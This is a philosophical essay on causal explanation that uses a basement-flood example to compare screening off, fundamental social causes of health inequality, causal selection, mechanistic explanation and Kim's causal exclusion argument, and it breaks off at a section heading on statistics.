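The best-known argument for the nearest cause comes from the philosophy of biology. Biologists disagree about whether natural selection acts on genes or on whole organisms. Ernst Mayr and Stephen Jay Gould argued for organisms, and in the 1980s Robert Brandon tried to reconstruct their argument using the notion of screening off. An organism's genes (its genotype) help produce its observable traits (its phenotype), which affect how many offspring it has. Suppose a gene gives hares a white coat, which hides them in snow. A hare that has the gene but has rolled in soot is as easy to catch as any other black hare. Among hares with equally white coats, those with the gene do no better than those without it. The phenotype therefore screens off the genotype from reproductive success. Brandon took screening off to mark the level at which selection acts, and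 concluded that biologists should explain differences in reproductive success by differences in phenotype.

The flood has the same structure, because the power cut screens off the storm. An owner who already knows about the power cut learns nothing more about the chance of a flood from hearing about the storm. The storm does not screen off the power cut, because an owner who knows only about the storm should put the chance of a flood at 0.45 and raise it to 0.8 on hearing that the power failed.

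Elliott Sober replied that a cause that is screened off can still be a cause and still explain. The flood model supports his view. The storm affects the flood only through the power supply, so the state of the power supply screens off the storm. If screening off disqualified a cause, nothing that worked entirely through an intermediate step could be a cause, which would rule out most of the causes we know.

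Brandon's conclusion about explanation doesn't depend on denying that genes are causes, so it could hold even if Sober's point is correct. Hitchcock attacked it in *Screening-off and Visibility to Selection* (1997), judging the reconstruction unsuccessful. He questioned whether biologists should prefer explanations by phenotype just because phenotypes screen off genotypes. Brandon defended that inference in his *Reply to Hitchcock* (1997) and rejected two supposed counterexamples.

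The flood model gives some reason to side with Hitchcock. In that model the pump stops exactly when the power fails, so each event screens off the other and the test cannot rank them. Suppose also that the floor gets wet exactly when water comes over the rim of the pump's pit. This later event then screens off the pump, the power cut and the storm, so by Brandon's standard it is the best explanation of the flood. That explanation is true and makes the flood certain, but the owner could have inferred it from the wet floor.

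Whether a remote cause makes a worse explanation also depends on the question. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber took up this issue in 2002. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) credits them, among others, with sorting the contrasts behind why-questions into kinds, such as contrasts between objects and between times. Suppose one street has an overhead power line and another has a buried line that storms cannot reach. Basements flood on 19.8% of nights in the first street and 13.5% in the second. A power cut is equally dangerous in both streets, so "the pumps stopped" describes the floods in either street but doesn't explain the difference. The explanation has to mention storms and the overhead line. Van Bouwel defends a similar pluralism about social science in *On microfoundations and macrofoundations*. He thinks different explanatory interests in social science call for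 explanations at different levels.

### The causes of causes in public health

The strongest case for explaining by an early cause comes from research on why poorer people die younger. In the United States in 2005, the death rate among men aged 25 to 64 was 821 per 100,000 for those with fewer than 12 years of education, 605 for those with exactly 12, and 249 for those with more. Among women the figures were 472, 352 and 165. Most epidemiologists explain such gaps by causes close to the disease, such as smoking, diet and cholesterol.

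Link and Phelan (1995), in *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease*, objected to playing down the social conditions behind these risks. Some epidemiologists treated a person's socioeconomic status (education, income and occupation) as a mere proxy for the true causes, which lie nearer the disease. This view denies that status is a cause, and is open to Sober's reply. Link and Phelan also cite studies of misfortunes that ill health could not have caused, such as the closure of car plants. Workers who lost their jobs in the closures were more likely to suffer mental health problems than workers whose plants stayed open.

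Other researchers accepted that social conditions are causes but treated them as a starting point. Once they had found the mechanisms, they lost interest in the conditions that had led them there. Link and Phelan's answer to them is the theory of fundamental causes. Phelan, Link and Tehranifar (2010), in *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Health Inequalities*, list four features of such a cause:

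- It affects many diseases.
- It does so through many risk factors.
- It involves resources, such as money, knowledge, power and useful social connections, that people can use to avoid risks or to limit the harm once they fall ill.
- Its association with health persists over time because new mediators replace old ones.

A fundamental cause differs from the storm because new mechanisms replace those that are blocked. A battery that always runs the pump ends the storm's effect on the basement, because storms have no other way of flooding it. Cleaning up the water supply did not end poverty's effect on health. During a cholera epidemic, richer people could keep away from infected districts. When heart disease became the greater danger, they could pay for better treatment and food. After screening tests for cervical and breast cancer became available, women with more education and income were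 more likely to have them. Phelan and colleagues call such resources a "cause of causes".

In *Fundamental Causality*, Freese and Lutfey separate two questions that this theory brings together. The first is why poorer people are less healthy in a particular population at a particular time, which a full list of the mediators there would answer. The second is why the same gap appears in almost every population that researchers have studied, although the diseases differ. No list of mediators can answer this, because the mediators change from one place or period to the next. The answer requires what they call a "metamechanism", a reason why new mechanisms tend to favour the same people as the old ones. This is the best argument for the early link, because it identifies a fact that the remote cause explains and the nearest causes do not.

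### Testing the theory

The theory was meant to explain the gap in death rates, so finding another gap would not test it. Phelan and colleagues therefore derived a prediction in *"Fundamental Causes" of Social Inequalities in Mortality* (2004). If richer people live longer because they use their resources, their advantage should shrink where resources don't help, as with diseases that nobody knows how to prevent or treat. The team used a survey that had followed 370,930 Americans for nine years and recorded who died. Two physician-epidemiologists rated how preventable each cause of death was. Lung cancer and the most common form of heart disease scored high, while brain cancer and irregular heartbeat scored low. As predicted, social status made significantly more difference to deaths from the preventable causes.

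That study grouped all the preventable causes together, so a few common diseases could have produced the result. Mackenbach, Kulhánová and colleagues (2015), in *Variations in the relation between education and cause-specific mortality*, separated 18 preventable causes of death from six others in 19 European populations. For each cause, they calculated the relative risk, which is the death rate among people with little education divided by the rate among people with higher education. The table gives the median relative risk for each group of causes.

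| What could prevent the deaths | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in behaviour | 2.35 | 2.30 |
| Medical treatment | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Injury prevention | 1.94 | 1.40 |
| Any of these | 2.15 | 1.90 |
| Nothing known | 1.53 | 1.43 |

The prediction mostly holds, but several results fit the theory poorly. Injury prevention makes no difference to the gap among women. In the Spanish and Italian populations, inequality was about the same for preventable deaths as for other deaths, although resources there are quite unequal. In Madrid, less educated women were less likely than highly educated women to die of lung cancer, with a relative risk of 0.61. Mackenbach and colleagues attribute this to educated women in southern Europe having taken up smoking first. The theory describes how people with resources escape a danger once they know about it, but not what happens when a new danger starts as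 an expensive fashion.

Another difficulty is that the relative risk for deaths that nobody can prevent, in the bottom row of the table, is about 1.5. If resources were the whole explanation, it should be close to 1. Part of the excess may come from misclassification. Mackenbach and colleagues counted stomach cancer as not preventable, yet deaths from it have fallen greatly in many countries. Among men, its relative risk was 1.95, compared with 1.21 for prostate cancer, which they counted as treatable. The study is stronger evidence that the two groups of diseases differ than that the use of resources explains the difference.

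More direct evidence for replacement comes from cases where researchers can observe a mediator appearing. Mackenbach and colleagues describe American research on smoking and lung cancer. Better-educated people had no advantage in the 1950s, but a sharp gap opened in their favour as news of the danger spread unevenly during the 1960s and 1970s.

Schmitz, Lazarevič and Luy (2024), in *No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks*, studied 2,421 German monks, born between 1840 and 1959, whose status brought them no extra resources. The "padres" had university degrees and often ran the monastery, while the "brothers" worked as cooks, gardeners or gatekeepers. Both had the same food, housing and medical care. Survival did not differ significantly between the two groups in any of six birth cohorts. In the largest cohort, 890 men born between 1900 and 1919, the average age at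 death among those who had died was 75.1 for brothers and 74.1 for padres. In the oldest cohort, padres died 6.5 years later on average, but with only 58 men it is too small to show much. Monasteries also turned away men in poor health, which may have removed some differences before the study began.

If the result is right, socioeconomic status acts on health through nearer causes, like any other remote cause. A monastery closes most of the usual routes from status to health at once, and the effect of status then seems to disappear, as the storm's effect does when the pump has a battery. Calling status "fundamental" can then mean that its effect persists when mediators are replaced one at a time, because people with resources find other routes.

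### How well defined is the early link?

Interventionists ask what change to socioeconomic status would improve health, and the theory is less clear on this. Income, schooling and occupation go together, but someone could change one without the others. The economist Angus Deaton called the combined idea of socioeconomic status "useless for thinking about policy". According to Freese and Lutfey, economists have found that extra income from outside sources does little for health in the short or medium term, and that education matters more in the United States. Reforms that raised the school-leaving age come closer to an intervention, and Mackenbach and colleagues cite evidence from these reforms that at least part of the link between education and mortality is causal.

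Freese and Lutfey also think that "resources" covers too much. Better-off Americans are more likely to wear seat belts, but every car has them and everyone knows what they are for, so unequal access can't explain the difference. If researchers say only that richer people are better able to "harness" the benefits of medicine, their explanation comes close to being circular. Freese and Lutfey suggest further metamechanisms. For example, an executive who cares nothing about her health may still gain from living among neighbours who care about theirs. Adding metamechanisms preserves the claim that status is a fundamental cause, but makes the explanation of why it is one less unified.

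Status isn't the first link in the chain either, since Phelan and colleagues accept that money and power have causes of their own in a society's economic and political structures. If a cause were explanatory because it came earlier, they should have gone back to those structures, and then to whatever produced them. They stop at status because its effect persists while the mediators change, which has nothing to do with its position in the chain.

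The epidemiologist Nancy Krieger has criticised the usual distinction between "proximal" and "distal" causes of disease because it confuses distance in time and space with levels of organisation and with causal strength. A law is a large-scale social fact, but a law that closes a clinic can harm a patient the same day. She wants researchers to state the level at which a cause operates and the pathway by which it leads to disease. Her criticism does not weaken the case for studying social causes, which *The indispensability of race in medicine* makes using the example of air pollution. If epidemiologists measured only factors nearer to disease than race, they could show that polluted air raises the risk of asthma, but not that racism exposes black people to more of it.

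### Deliberate acts and the source of an outcome

Lawyers often stop at a link in the middle of the chain. Suppose the storm blows open the cabinet that controls a street's electricity, and a passer-by throws the switch as a joke. If a basement floods, the owner will blame the passer-by and say little about the storm. In *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that when a free and deliberate human act leads to a harm, people usually trace the harm back to that act and no further. They do not treat the harm as a consequence of whatever gave the person the opportunity. Hart and Honoré regarded this as part of the ordinary notion of a cause, which courts borrow.

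By Woodward's test, the storm is still a cause, since without it the door would have stayed shut and the lights would have stayed on. One can therefore read Hart and Honoré's principle as a rule about which cause to mention, as Lewis would have done. He set aside the "principles of invidious discrimination" by which people single out one cause from the rest, because he wanted to analyse what it is to be a cause at all.

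Broadbent (2010), in *Causes of causes*, thinks that philosophers have been too quick to separate being a cause from being singled out as the cause. If a driver swerves off the road and hits a pedestrian, we seem to blame the driver because he caused the injury. On Lewis's view, the swerve is one of countless causes, and we single it out as the cause because we blame the driver. Broadbent adds that people choose among causes whenever they use causal claims to predict, manipulate or assign responsibility, so this choice may be part of what a causal claim means.

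The example damages Lewis's account less than it seems to. He can say that the driver's swerve was a cause, that it was also careless, and that we blame the driver for both reasons. Whether the swerve was a cause then doesn't depend on the blame. But Broadbent is right that an account of causes that doesn't cover how people select among them leaves out much of what people do when they explain.

In their work on free will, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed a more systematic way to pick out one link in a causal chain. They call a variable the causal source of an outcome if, of all the variables that precede the outcome, it has the strongest invariant relation to it. Suppose that scientists secretly manipulate a man's brain so that he decides to commit a murder. If they would have brought about the murder another way had he resisted, their intention has a more invariant relation to the killing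 than his decision does, so their intention is the source of the killing. Ordinarily nobody manipulates people in this way, so the source of a person's act can be her own decision even if earlier events caused that decision.

In the flood example, the proposal ranks the pump's stopping as the best candidate, followed by the power cut and then the storm. Replacing or burying the line changes the storm's effect but not the power cut's. If the owner connects a battery, power cuts become harmless, but the effect of the pump's stopping remains 0.7. In a chain with one route, invariance favours the later links, since every extra link is another place where the connection can break. Where new routes open as old ones close, it can favour an early link, as with a manipulator who has a backup plan or a rich family facing a new disease. Invariance therefore explains better than position does why the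 nearest cause seems right in some cases and a remote cause in others.

Hannah Tierney and David Glick objected that Deery and Nahmias rely on two forms of invariance, which can conflict. For instance, one relation might hold under more background conditions while another holds over more changes to the cause itself, leaving it unclear which is stronger. Tierney and Glick argued that any way of settling the conflict either assigns moral responsibility to the wrong people or undermines the reply to the manipulation cases. This is a serious problem for a theory that requires exactly one source for each act, but someone explaining a flood can report both kinds of invariance.

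### Which cause people choose

Psychologists have asked whether ordinary people share the lawyers' interest in deliberate acts. *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains* (McClure, Hilton and Sutton, 2007) reports four experiments on chains that included both human acts and physical events and ended badly, for example in a forest fire. *Selecting explanations from causal chains* (Hilton, McClure and Sutton, 2010) examines whether statistical principles explain a preference for voluntary causes. If people cite an arsonist rather than a dry wind only because arson makes a fire more probable, they are not favouring human action as such.

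Experiments reviewed in Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* suggest that when causes act together, both probability and blame affect which one people single out. In one story, a professor and a member of the office staff each take a pen from a secretary's desk, leaving the secretary unable to write down an important message. Only staff are allowed to take pens. Participants rated the professor's act as more of a cause, although the problem required both acts. Rarity has a similar effect. When lightning strikes dry leaves and starts a fire, people cite the lightning, because dry leaves are common.

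Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Joshua Knobe proposed a formula for these judgements in 2017. It combines how necessary a cause is for the effect with how sufficient it is, and weights the two by how often the cause occurs. When an effect needs both C and A, the strength of C comes out as

1 − Pr(C) + Pr(A) × Pr(C)

If lightning has a probability of 0.1 and dry leaves 0.9, the lightning has a strength of 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.99 and the leaves 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. When either cause would be enough alone, the strength of C is Pr(C), so the more common cause is stronger. Experiments have also found this reversal.

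Tobias Gerstenberg and Icard tested the formula with animations in which balls A and B had to get past blockers to knock ball E through a gate. When both balls were needed and both got through, participants overwhelmingly said that E went through because of the ball that was usually stopped. The formula fits most of the patterns in the results but misses at least one. When both balls were stopped, it predicts that people will cite the ball that is usually stopped, but participants chose each ball half the time.

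People also have to guess which question they are answering. Asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton replied that that was where the money was, as if the question had been why he didn't rob somewhere else. Besch and Gerstenberg gave 200 people 15 short stories and split them into four groups. One group read a why-question about each story and chose the alternative that the questioner had in mind. The other three groups judged what was likely to happen next, what was most similar to what had happened, or what could have happened instead. The first group's choices correlated most closely with judgements of what could have happened instead (r = 0.82), followed by similarity (0.62) and prior expectation (0.58). The study did not use causal chains, but it suggests that people may disagree about which link matters partly because they are comparing the outcome with different alternatives.

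This does not show that causation itself depends on what is normal. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have hit it, people say that Suzy's throw was the cause and Billy's was not, however often either of them throws rocks. Woodward cites experiments with simulated collisions in which the frequency of the causes had no effect on such judgements. He concludes that people make several kinds of causal judgement for different purposes, of which choosing among causes is only one. On his account, someone can accept that the storm caused the flood and still think the power cut is the better thing to mention.

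One purpose of choosing a cause may be to identify the best thing to change. In the flood model, a battery for the pump lowers the chance of a flood from 0.198 to 0.1, while burying the line lowers it only to 0.135, so the pump is the better link to change. Woodward gives an example that favors the earlier cause. A malnourished person with a weakened immune system dies of an infection, and almost any of a large number of infections would have had the same result. A coroner will probably record the infection as the cause. Woodward thinks there is much to be said for naming the malnutrition instead, because feeding people protects them better than trying to prevent each infection separately.

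## Views that require a mechanism, and how far down it must go

Choosing the right cause still leaves open how that cause produced its effect. "The basement flooded because the power failed" gives a cause and an effect but not the steps between them. Mechanists hold that a full explanation also describes those steps, or how the parts of the mechanism worked together. Without that, they think, a causal claim identifies a dependence that itself needs explaining.

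### What a mechanism adds

Salmon required a continuous physical process between cause and effect, so he thought that describing a regularity was not enough to explain something. In one of his examples, which Siegel and Craver (2023) discuss in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, a child asks why the waves are creeping towards her sandcastle. A parent can truthfully tell her that tides come in and go out at regular times. This would let her predict when the water will reach the castle, but the low tide does not cause the high tide. Both depend on the moon. Salmon also denied that the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, is explanatory. The law relates a gas's pressure (p), volume (V) and temperature (T), with n for the amount of gas and R for a constant, but it leaves out the molecules, whose motions and collisions he thought caused the gas's behaviour.

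*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) argues that biologists know much more about how things happen than an account of energy exchanges can capture. It defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. A nerve cell, for instance, passes on a signal by releasing molecules that drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the next cell, which changes that cell's voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are the activities. In a diagram A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and if nobody can name that activity, the explanation has a gap.

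The history of protein synthesis gives an example of such a gap. A cell builds a protein by joining amino acids in a definite order. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that showed where in the cell this happens and what supplies the energy, but it included nothing that could put the amino acids in order. In 1954 James Watson proposed that RNA has holes of different shapes and that each amino acid falls into the hole that fits it. Biologists then found that the RNA in question hardly varies between species whose DNA differs greatly, so its holes could not account for the variety of proteins. Researchers still knew which activity was missing and therefore what to look for.

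Some scientists have held themselves to a similar standard. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the current that crosses a nerve cell's membrane at different voltages. Goodman-Wilson (2011) points out in *The Manipulated Mechanism* that Hodgkin and Huxley held the voltage at values they chose, which gave them evidence of causes and not just correlations. But they warned readers not to take the equations as an explanation, and they doubted that all the terms stood for real things in the membrane. The equations do explain something by Woodward's test, because they show what the current would be at other voltages.

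Siegel and Craver reconcile the two verdicts by separating the question of why an event happened from the question of why a regularity holds. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. The gas law helps to explain why it popped, because heating the gas is a way of changing its volume. Several leading mechanists, including Craver, accept this and use Woodward's account of what makes a cause relevant. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates that fact in symbols, and an explanation has to mention molecules. On this version of the view, the power cut explains Tuesday's flood without any description of the pump, which is needed only to explain why power cuts flood this basement.

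### Intermediate events and working parts

The pump's stopping is a mediator between the power cut and the flood, whereas the impeller, the wheel that pushes the water, is a component of the pump. The owner can break the connection between a cause and a mediator, here by fitting a battery that keeps the pump running when the power goes off. Nobody can separate the pump's working from its parts in this way, because the pump is working whenever the motor, impeller and valve are all doing what they do in a working pump. Most mechanists therefore say that the activities of the parts constitute the pump's working rather than cause it.

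Some parts of a pump are irrelevant to how it lifts water, such as the paint on the casing. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises Craver's 2007 test for relevance, called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism if changing the part changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes the part. Jamming the impeller stops the pump from lifting water, and switching on the pump turns the impeller. The paint fails both conditions. Neuroscientists run both kinds of experiment when they disable part of an animal's brain to see whether the animal can still learn a maze, and record from that part while an animal learns one.

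Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini objected in 2017 that nobody can carry out both halves of the test as interventions in Woodward's sense. Switching on the pump would have to affect the impeller only through the pump's working. But the switch sends current to the motor, which turns the impeller, and the pump's working is not a further event in between. Schindler (2013), in *Mechanistic explanation*, objects that the test is symmetrical. It relates the pump and the impeller in the same way in both directions, although the parts explain the whole and not the reverse.

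Craver has since revised the account. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), Craver, Glennan and Povich argue that the critics conflate several questions, such as how researchers discover which parts matter and what makes a part matter. They answer the second question by defining a component as a part whose activity lies causally between the mechanism's input and output, an idea that Harinen (2014) had explored in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*. The impeller, for example, turns after the current arrives and before the water leaves. Baumgartner and his colleagues prefer to infer that parts constitute a whole when every attempt to change the whole without changing any of its parts fails.

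If Craver and colleagues are right, a component of the pump is also a mediator inside it, and describing the pump's components adds links to a chain, much as adding M to the flood model did. But a chain of variables may still leave out what matters about a machine. In *Can Structural Equations Explain How Mechanisms Explain?*, Cartwright gives the example of her toaster. Pressing the lever lowers the rack, which closes a circuit and switches on the heating element, and the heat expands a metal strip that eventually releases the rack. Structural equations can record these dependences, but she thinks they describe what the toaster does and leave out the arrangement of parts that makes it do so. Peter Menzies thought that equations could represent the arrangement too. Cartwright concedes that they can, but says his approach buries the important information in the descriptions of the variables.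 The flood model partly supports her, since M := P holds because somebody wired the pump to the mains, and no equation represents the wiring.

### Individuals as the cogs and wheels

The social theorist Jon Elster held that an explanation must reveal the inner workings of what it explains, its "nuts and bolts" and its "cogs and wheels", as Van Bouwel reports in *Dimensions of the Methodological Individualism/Holism Debate*. For Elster, these parts are individuals, with their beliefs, aims and actions. The sociologist Peter Hedström made a similar demand central to the school of analytical sociology.

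Sociologists often illustrate the demand for a mechanism with a diagram by James Coleman, which they call Coleman's boat. A large social fact, such as an improvement in living conditions, is at the top left, and another, such as a revolution, is at the top right. Coleman allows no arrow directly between them. Instead, one arrow runs down from the improved conditions to individuals' frustration, a second runs along the bottom from frustration to aggression, and a third runs up from the aggression of many individuals to the revolution.

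Little (2012), in *Explanatory Autonomy and Coleman's Boat*, agrees that social causes must work through individuals but denies that every explanation has to describe what those individuals do. One of his examples is the claim that organisational shortcomings at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lead to safety violations in the nuclear industry. Anyone who makes this claim should have good grounds for thinking that officials and plant managers behave in ways that would connect the two, but need not trace who did what.

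Little's distinction is also useful outside sociology. Requiring that a mechanism exist is much weaker than requiring the explainer to describe it. The owner of the basement can be confident that something connects the power supply to the water without knowing what it is. Only the requirement to describe the mechanism risks an infinite regress.

### How one unexplained link becomes two

If the flood model leaves out the pump, a single arrow runs from the power cut to the flood, and someone may ask how one leads to the other. Adding the pump gives two arrows, and the same question arises about each. How does a power cut stop a pump, and how does a stopped pump flood a basement? Adding a variable W for whether water rises over the rim of the pump's pit gives a chain with three links, P → M → W → Y.

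Inserting n intermediate steps into a link produces n + 1 links, so describing more of the process increases the number of links whose own mechanism is undescribed. In the power cut example, the three links have effects of 1, 0.7 and 1, which multiply to 0.7, the same total effect as before the steps were inserted. Mediation analysis, a statistical method, divides an effect among its routes, and in a chain with a single route this leaves the total unchanged.

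Adding links to a mechanism need not add mystery, since each new link covers a smaller step than the one it replaces. But on a strict form of the mechanists' requirement, a cause explains its effect only if the speaker describes a mechanism that connects them, and only if every link in that mechanism explains in the same sense. Any finished description has a last layer of links with no mechanism described inside them. Those links do not explain, so neither do the links they make up, nor the original cause. Since no one could meet this requirement, it cannot be what distinguishes a good explanation from a bad one. Elster comes close to it when he writes that a belief in local causality compels us to look for "mechanisms of ever-finer grain", though he may mean only that scientists should keep looking.

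### Where an explanation can stop

The obvious place to stop requiring mechanisms is fundamental physics. Stuart Glennan argued in 1996 that mechanisms are the hidden connection between cause and effect that David Hume had looked for, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* reports. On his view, every causal law has a mechanism behind it except the basic laws of physics. That could end the regress in nature, but requiring explanations to go that far down is a poor rule. It would mean that nobody has yet explained a flood, since nobody has described one in terms of elementary particles. Stopping at basic physics also weakens the case for requiring mechanisms at all. If causal links at that level can explain without a mechanism, the lack of one is not enough to stop a cause from explaining. A mechanist can answer that an explanation must include a mechanism only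 where one exists. The mechanism would then be required for completeness, which on Railton's account is a matter of degree.

In practice, scientists stop much earlier. Machamer and colleagues observe that explanations in each field "bottom out" in entities and activities that the field treats as unproblematic. Molecular biologists stop at large molecules, small molecules and ions, and at activities such as fitting together, bonding, diffusing and conducting electrical impulses. They rarely go on to the quantum mechanics of the chemical bond. The stopping point changes over time. Seventeenth-century natural philosophers explained things by the pushing and turning of bodies, and later scientists added chemical and electrical forces.

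The philosopher John Watkins claimed in 1952 that human dispositions give social science a "natural stopping-place", because everyone knows them from daily life. Ylikoski, in *Micro, Macro, and Mechanisms*, denies that any level is a natural stopping point, because one field researches what another takes for granted. That seems right, so a field's usual practice is a weak reason for stopping at a given level. If a sociologist stops at a familiar motive, that motive may be the part of the account that most needs explaining. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, complains that mechanists have promised but not yet supplied standards for choosing the right causes, parts and levels.

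Interventions offer a better reason to stop asking for further mechanisms. A description of a mechanism consists of more causal claims, each of which needs support. Saying that the power cut stopped the pump and that the stopped pump let the water rise, for example, replaces one causal claim with two. Someone who accepted no causal claim without a mechanism could never accept any, because they would have no accepted claims from which to build the mechanism. At some level, people have to accept that one thing causes another because changing the first changes the second. They accepted that pushing moves things long before anyone knew that the electrons in two surfaces repel each other. Ylikoski, who favours mechanisms, agrees that a theory of them presupposes an account of causation. He recommends Woodward's, partly because it applies at any level.

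On this view, an explanation may stop at any link that interventions support. The electrician's coin tosses show that a power cut raises the chance of a flood by 0.7, even if nobody has looked inside the pump. Ylikoski also warns against confusing the role of mechanisms in explanation with their role as evidence. A randomised trial can show that a drug works without showing how. Knowing a mechanism is not enough to determine the total effect, because another route may cancel the mechanism's effect, as the town's sluice did for storms.

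Knowing the mechanism is still useful. An owner who knows about the pump can see that a battery would protect the basement, which she could not learn from the coin tosses alone. But this is additional knowledge about her house, and her first explanation was already true and supported by evidence.

Bradford Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, stops the regress differently, by arguing that the downward question is a new question. He distinguishes the reasons why an event occurred from the reasons why those reasons are reasons. Suppose a match lit because someone struck it. The oxygen in the room is a reason why the striking is a reason, and in this case it is also a reason why the match lit. But suppose Jill throws a rock at a window, Joan catches the rock and the window stays intact. Joan's catch is a reason why the window is intact only because Jill threw the rock,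 yet Jill's throw is not a reason why the window is intact.

"Because the power failed" is then a complete answer to why the basement flooded. The pump's dependence on mains electricity is a reason why the power cut was a reason. Speakers often mention both because they expect the follow-up question. Similarly, a friend asked whether Caleb is coming to a party may reply that he is ill, which is helpful, although the strict answer is "no". Skow thinks that Hempel made this kind of mistake when he treated laws of nature as part of the answer. A rock dropped from one metre lands at about 4.4 metres a second. For Skow, the drop is the reason, and the law relating speed to height is a reason why the drop is a reason.

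Skow's critics doubt that the line between the two questions is so sharp. *Levels of reasons why and answers to why-questions* (Lawler 2018) rejects the assumption that only reasons of the first kind belong in an answer. Pincock (2017), reviewing Skow's book *Reasons Why*, thinks Skow is unfair to Woodward. If being a cause consists partly in a general pattern of dependence, then the pattern may properly be part of the reason. This matters little for the regress, because even if a good answer to the first question must include why the power cut mattered, it does not have to include why that mattered in turn. The distinction works better for wiring and laws than for intermediate events, because the pump's stopping is a cause of the flood and so answers both questions.

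### Whether the lowest level does all the causal work

The regress so far has concerned how much an explainer must say. Some philosophers fear that lower-level causes leave no causal role for higher-level ones, which would make "the pump stopped" a false explanation and not just an incomplete one. Jaegwon Kim developed the best-known argument of this kind, about minds. The outline below uses the example of a sprained ankle whose pain makes someone want an ice pack.

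1. Suppose that the pain, H, causes the wish for an ice pack, H*.
2. A mental state cannot change unless some physical state changes too. Philosophers express this by saying that the mental supervenes on the physical. So H has a physical basis L, a state of the brain, and H* has a physical basis L*.
3. Once L* occurs, H* occurs too. H can therefore bring about H* only by bringing about L*.
4. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. For L*, that cause is L.
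5. H and L are different properties.
6. Physical effects do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes, as a death does when two bullets reach the heart together.
7. So L causes L* and H does not. Since H could cause H* only by way of L*, H does not cause H* either.

Most philosophers who reject immaterial souls accept that the mental supervenes on the physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) gives the usual arguments for two other premises. The first is that physical causes are sufficient, as suggested by the fact that physicists have never had to appeal to a purely mental event to fill a gap in a physical process. The second is that actions do not generally have two independent causes, one mental and one physical, because the constant agreement between them would be an intolerable coincidence. Lynne Rudder Baker replied that if the sufficiency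 of physical causes threatens ordinary explanations that cite people's beliefs and wishes, we should give up that principle.

The argument does not seem to depend on minds. If H is the pump's stopping and L is the motion of its molecules, the same reasoning suggests that the pump's stopping did not flood the basement. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, extends this reasoning to smaller levels. Molecules would lose their causal power to atoms, and atoms would lose theirs to electrons and quarks. If there is always a smaller level, every level loses its causal power to the one below, and nothing causes anything. Physicists have found no parts inside electrons or quarks, but that does not prove there are none.

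Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer who argues that, until physicists settle whether matter has a bottom level, it is an open question whether cancer ever causes death. This argument must contain a mistake, because we know that some things cause others without knowing whether matter has a bottom level. Block finds the mistake in the assumption that a sufficient cause at one level excludes a sufficient cause at another. A pain and its underlying brain state are not independent causes, as two bullets that kill the same person are, because the brain state determines whether there is a pain. It also makes no sense to add up their causal contributions and object that the total exceeds 100%.

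Kim had already offered one way to stop the drainage, which was to apply his argument only to two properties of the same thing, such as being in pain and being in the brain state that plays the role of pain. The argument then would not cover a whole and its parts, such as a ten-kilogram pump that can crack a tile and its molecules, none of which can. Block replies that supervenience connects large things with small ones, so causal power still drains downwards in the version of the argument that relies on supervenience.

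In *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation*, Kim later explained that he had aimed the argument at people who think that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them. If the properties are identical, there is only one cause, so no causal power can drain from one to the other. A pump therefore keeps its causal power if its working is identical to its parts' moving in a certain arrangement. But a pump can stop because a bearing seizes or because the current fails, and these leave its parts in different states. Kim holds that a psychological state which different physical structures can produce is really several narrower states, one for each structure. By the same reasoning, "the pump stopped" would not name a single kind of cause.

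### Whether a higher-level cause can pass Woodward's test

Interventionists need not accept that an effect has a fixed amount of causation to divide among its causes. For Woodward, pain causes the wish for an ice pack if changing the pain in the right way would change the wish, and anyone who has taken a painkiller has some evidence that it would. The brain state can pass the same test, and the fact that one passes is no reason to deny that the other is a cause.

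Baumgartner has argued since 2009 that Woodward's own definitions do not allow this reply. Suppose a basement has two pumps that lift A and B litres a minute, and it floods when the total, T = A + B, falls below 20. Changing T requires changing A or B, and each of these affects the water. If T, A and B are separate variables in the model, the change reaches the water by a route that bypasses T, which Woodward's third condition forbids. Changing T while holding A and B fixed is arithmetically impossible. Under the definition as written, then, the total never causes a flood. If we replace T with a pain, and A and B with its physical basis, interventionism seems to lead to Kim's conclusion. Baumgartner and Casini found much the same obstacle in Craver's test for components.

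Woodward responded by changing the definition. His original conditions were meant for variables that can vary separately, and he thinks it makes no sense to ask what would happen if a total changed while all its parts stayed the same. Under the new definition, an intervention on T may also change A and B, provided the intervention has no other route to the water.

Baumgartner replies that under the new definition, every experiment that changes T also changes A or B, so no result can show whether the total made the difference or only the separate pumps did. He is right, which means that no trial of a painkiller can refute or support Kim. The two hypotheses predict the same result for every possible change, so they differ only if causing an outcome involves more than making a difference to it. Salmon's continuous processes are the obvious candidate for what more is involved, but anyone who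 relies on them to deny that the pump's stopping caused the flood must also deny that the power cut caused it, regardless of what the molecules were doing.

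## The view that causal statistics measures effects and does not explain outcomes

By Woodward's test, a power cut raises the chance of a flood by 0.7. But the owner asked why her basement flooded on Tuesday, and some statisticians think their subject can supply the number but not the explanation. Asking about the effects of causes means starting from a cause and asking what it will do, whereas asking about the causes of effects means starting from an outcome and asking what brought it about. Gelman (2010), in *Causality and Statistical Learning*, credits the distinction to John Stuart Mill, who drew it in 1843.

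### Holland's case for starting with effects

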